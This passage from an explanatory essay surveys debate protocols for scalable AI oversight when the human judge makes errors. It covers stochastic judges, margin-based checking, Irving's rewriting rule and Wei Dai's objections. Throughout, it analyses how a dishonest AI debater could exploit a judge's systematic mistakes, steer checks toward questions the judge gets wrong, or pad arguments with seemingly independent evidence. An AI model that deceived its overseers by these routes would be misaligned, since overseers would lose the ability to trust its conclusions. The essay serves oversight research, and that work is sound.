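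Each cycle has three questions and one wrong answer, so the share of wrong answers approaches one third. In a search with 103 questions, the judge gives at least 22 wrong answers, but the strategy can handle only 20. The protocol would need another way to test step 700,000, such as a different calculation of the same result.

### When the judge's answers vary at random

Doubly-efficient debate can also handle judgements that vary from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as the result of picking a person at random and asking their opinion. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice predicts what share of them would say it is, such as three quarters.

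At each step, Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes", and the debaters randomly draw "yes" or "no" using that probability. Each contributes a random number, so neither can control the draw alone. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The protocol then puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her prediction, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the final result of the computation decides the winner.

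This works only if small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the result. If no probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ, for some constant K. An average of many people's answers meets this condition with a small K. No small K works if the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because changing one answer reverses the result.

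The number of people the protocol requires grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. Even with K = 1, the constants in the proof imply about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The honest debater then wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

Asking more people can't correct a mistake that many of them share. If 60 per cent of people wrongly believe that a study is flawed, Alice can win by predicting 60 per cent, because the protocol compares her prediction with people's opinions rather than with the truth.

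Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge may be wrong about an arbitrary but limited-size set of questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise treats only systematic errors as a threat, since random errors should average out during training.

### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

Another approach is to accept only arguments whose conclusion would stay the same if some of the answers were wrong. In the earlier debate about primes, one error about the number 91 was enough to change the total. But 78,498 of the numbers below one million are prime, so a debate about whether there are fewer than 100,000 would reach the wrong conclusion only if at least 21,502 answers were wrong.

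In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use such margins to check a single AI system without an opponent. The system first commits to its answers to all the smaller questions by publishing a short code computed from them, so it can later reveal any answer but not change it. It also proves that these answers lead to its conclusion. The checker then picks a few answers at random and compares them with the judge's. If the conclusion would survive changes to a share ε of the answers, the number of checks required is proportional to 1/ε.

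For example, an AI system that claims there are at least 100,000 primes up to one million must give at least 21,502 false answers, or 2.15 per cent of the total. Checking 138 answers at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer.

Chen and colleagues assume that the judge answers these checks correctly. Their method should also tolerate some mistakes by the judge, though this extension is an inference. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 10,000 composite numbers are prime. The AI system can include all of them in its false count, but it still needs 11,502 other false answers that the judge would recognise as false. The checker would need 259 checks instead of 138. If the judge were wrong about 21,502 composite numbers, no number of checks would expose the lie.

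*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* adds an opponent who can object that an argument has too small a margin. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, but the claim is false, then at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false statement by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single false statement could decide the matter, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol avoids this by making Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to such errors.

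The paper measures this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is about 4 for Alice's argument with 66 papers. Bob can always pick a part of a false argument at random in a way that gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false statement. The debaters then repeat the process on the part he picked. After three levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check is at least 1/64, so 191 debates find one with 95 per cent probability. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or almost a million. If the protocol can learn about the judge only by asking questions, the number of questions it needs grows at least in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels.

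The proof here also assumes that the judge answers correctly. If the judge wrongly accepts 8 of the 17 false statements about papers, Bob's chance of exposing Alice falls from 17 in 66 to 9 in 66. If the judge accepts all 17, the chance falls to zero. Alice chooses how to divide up her argument, so she can look for a division in which the judge makes enough mistakes. A large margin means she needs more errors, but it doesn't prevent her from finding them.

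Many useful arguments have no such margin. Chen and colleagues suggest adding it through redundancy, by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps only if the people don't all make the same mistake. One of the open research problems in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is whether there is a general method for making fragile arguments in ordinary language robust, as error correction does for computations.

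### Irving's rewriting rule

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for a judge who is wrong about a fixed set of questions. Irving assumes that this set makes up at most a fraction ε of some distribution of questions μ, but that nobody knows which questions are in it. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes.

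If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on every set of that size. Bob can choose the judge's real error set, so if Alice's statement is false and she relies on the judge's mistakes, he can correct all of them.

The claims about primes show which arguments pass this test. Suppose μ gives equal weight to each of the million numbers and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers. Alice can still win by claiming that there are fewer than 100,000 primes. Even if Bob declares 10,000 composite numbers prime, the count rises only to 88,498. At each split, she gives an upper limit that allows for every number Bob might overwrite being counted as prime. With an ε of 3 per cent, Bob could overwrite 30,000 answers and defeat her.

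Alice cannot win with any exact total, even the true one, because Bob can make it wrong by overwriting a single answer. Her loss therefore doesn't show that her statement is false. A protocol could run one debate on the statement and another on its opposite, and report that it has no answer if Alice loses both.

Bob can't write down his whole set, because the number of possible questions is far too large. Irving's solution uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

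1. The debaters receive the question they are to debate.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob as Cliff. For any question to the judge, Cliff can say whether it belongs to Bob's set.
3. The protocol draws questions from μ and asks Cliff about each one, to check that the set isn't larger than ε allows.
4. Alice and Bob hold the debate. Bob can overwrite the judge's answer to any question that Cliff includes in the set.

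Cliff returns to its saved state before every question, so its answers can't depend on how the debate is going. Otherwise, Bob could wait to see which question will decide the debate and add that one to his set. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff will say, so Alice can plan her argument around the answers she may lose. Checking the size of the set also takes little effort, because it requires answers from Cliff but none from the judge.

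Bob resembles a responder in the game who must choose in advance which questions to answer falsely. But ε limits the share of μ that his set covers, not the share of false answers in a debate, so the game's thresholds don't show how large ε can be.

Irving points out that the method may be too demanding for real AI systems, because Cliff has to work out a good set before the debate begins. Building the set gradually during the debate might help, but different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so the protocol can't simply give each branch its own share of ε. Debaters with limited computing power can also only use sets they can describe efficiently. Irving expects some useful guarantee would remain, but is not confident.

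The other unsolved problem is whether μ should be the natural or the induced distribution from the previous section. In a separate comment, Irving notes that systematic bias could make a conclusion unsafe even if the judge considered every branch of the argument. Debate only shortens that process, so it would have the same error unless the protocol corrects it.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments under Irving's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε. For many of the questions people would want the judge to answer, there is no source of correct answers to check the judge's against. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists how low systematic error has to be as an open problem.

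Irving gives two replies. One is that more time, expertise and people can sometimes produce more accurate answers, from which researchers could learn something about ε if they also knew μ. For example, if a panel of experts rechecked 300 answers to questions drawn from μ and found no errors, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. This assumes that the panel didn't miss any errors, for instance by making the same mistakes as the judge.

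The other reply is to raise ε until the AI systems can no longer make progress on a task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest ε at which the systems are still useful, but the judge's real error rate could be higher than that.

Wei Dai's other objection is that Bob may be able to defeat true statements too easily. It uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No method can do this for every program, but suppose the judge could always answer such questions correctly, and Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops. If μ gives equal weight to all programs, only a tiny fraction of them have answers relevant to T. Bob can overwrite all those answers, so Alice can't win unless she can prove the result without the judge.

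Wei Dai asks whether Bob can choose his set after seeing the question under debate. Irving's reply in the thread deals only with ε, but the protocol's steps imply that Bob can, because the protocol saves Cliff after the debaters receive the question.

There are about 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so even a trillion relevant ones would make up less than one part in 10^289. No realistic ε is small enough to stop Bob from overwriting them all. The same objection applies beyond the halting problem. If μ covered every question that people ask, all million questions about primes might make up less than 1 per cent of it. Bob could then overwrite every one, and the claim about primes would fail too.

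To prevent this, μ would have to give most of its weight to questions that matter in the debate at hand. But it is much harder to justify assuming that the judge is wrong about at most a share ε of those questions. The protocol therefore needs an estimate of the judge's accuracy on roughly the questions a dishonest debater would choose.

### Letting the judge abstain

Refusals do much less harm in the game than lies, which suggests letting a debate judge say "I don't know".

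In interval halving, a refusal wastes one question and a lie can waste three. If a share s of the answers are refusals and a share r are lies, the search takes (2M + 1)/(1 − s − 3r) questions. For the argument with 2^20 steps, a lie share of 30 per cent and no refusals, that is 410 questions. If the judge could recognise two thirds of the questions it would get wrong and refuse to answer them, r would fall to 10 per cent, s would rise to 20 per cent, and the search would take 82 questions.

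This is an inference from the game, and it helps only if judges can tell when they are likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a quarter of the verdicts that people gave with at least 85 per cent confidence were still wrong. An abstention also has to lead to some outcome. If it counts against either Alice or Bob, the other has a reason to steer the debate towards questions that the judge can't answer.

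Some protocols avoid this by giving no verdict. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces prover–estimator debate, in which an argument that is too sensitive to small errors produces no answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the result as safe for all questions but useful only for those with stable arguments. A debater could still try to prevent an answer by making the argument unstable.

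### Making errors one-sided

A questioner who knows which of the two answers may be false can succeed in the adaptive game with any share of lies below 1. A debate protocol could try to create this situation by having the judge accept one kind of verdict only with proof. For example, the judge could declare a number composite only after multiplying two smaller numbers to get it. A judge who multiplies correctly would then never call a prime composite, and Bob could correct the mistake about 91 by naming 7 and 13.

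This is also an inference, and few disputes outside mathematics allow such simple proofs. The direction of a judge's errors can also depend on which debater is exploiting them. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge accepted too many wrong solutions when there was no critic, but favoured the critic on almost every problem when criticisms could be long. One-sided errors would not help if the protocol fixed all its questions in advance, because the limit in the batch game is one quarter whether or not errors are one-sided.

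A protocol can set a separate limit for errors in each direction, even if both kinds can occur. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) does this for a person who checks the claims of a single language model. The person checks one detail per round, accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out. The proof limits the probability that the person accepts a false claim, whatever the model does.

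This rule is so strict that it can reject true claims. Suppose a random check exposes a false claim with a probability of one tenth, and the person gets 1 per cent of checks wrong at random. To accept a false claim less than 5 per cent of the time, the person must require 29 successful checks in a row. A true claim would pass all of them only 75 per cent of the time.

The game suggests tolerating a few failures and asking more questions. With 62 checks and up to two failures allowed, the person would still accept a false claim less than 5 per cent of the time and a true one about 98 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the person's errors are independent. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't, but it does assume a known limit on errors that holds whatever the model has said. They tested their approach only with language models in the person's role, so they did not measure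 how often people make such errors.

### Hiding which questions the judge will answer

In the game, hiding the questions helps only if the responder has to choose the lies before hearing the questions. A judge's mistaken beliefs are similar, because they exist before the debate starts. Debaters can exploit them by choosing the questions, so a protocol could choose the questions at random instead. It would have to draw them from a larger pool, because shuffling a fixed list would not stop the judge from getting the same questions wrong.

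Chen and colleagues' method has this form. The AI system commits to all its answers before it learns which ones the checker will examine, so it can't steer the checks towards the judge's errors. But this protects against a faulty judge only if the judge gets few items in the pool wrong. The AI system can't influence the pool when the computation is fixed in advance, as in the example with a million numbers, but when it writes the argument itself, it can fill the pool with steps that the judge gets wrong. In both cases, applying the method to a faulty judge is still an inference.

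Random checks are also poor at finding rare flaws. If one step among 2^20 is flawed, a thousand random checks have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Bob can point directly to the flawed step, but a dishonest debater can use the same freedom to direct the judge to a question that the judge gets wrong.

A protocol might combine the two methods by letting Bob choose the step and then picking at random from several ways of checking it. The judge's errors on those checks would have to be largely independent. AISI lists how to tell whether different pieces of evidence are independent as an open problem. It warns that an AI system could offer many arguments that appear independent but have the same source, and that people's biases are highly correlated over time and between judges.
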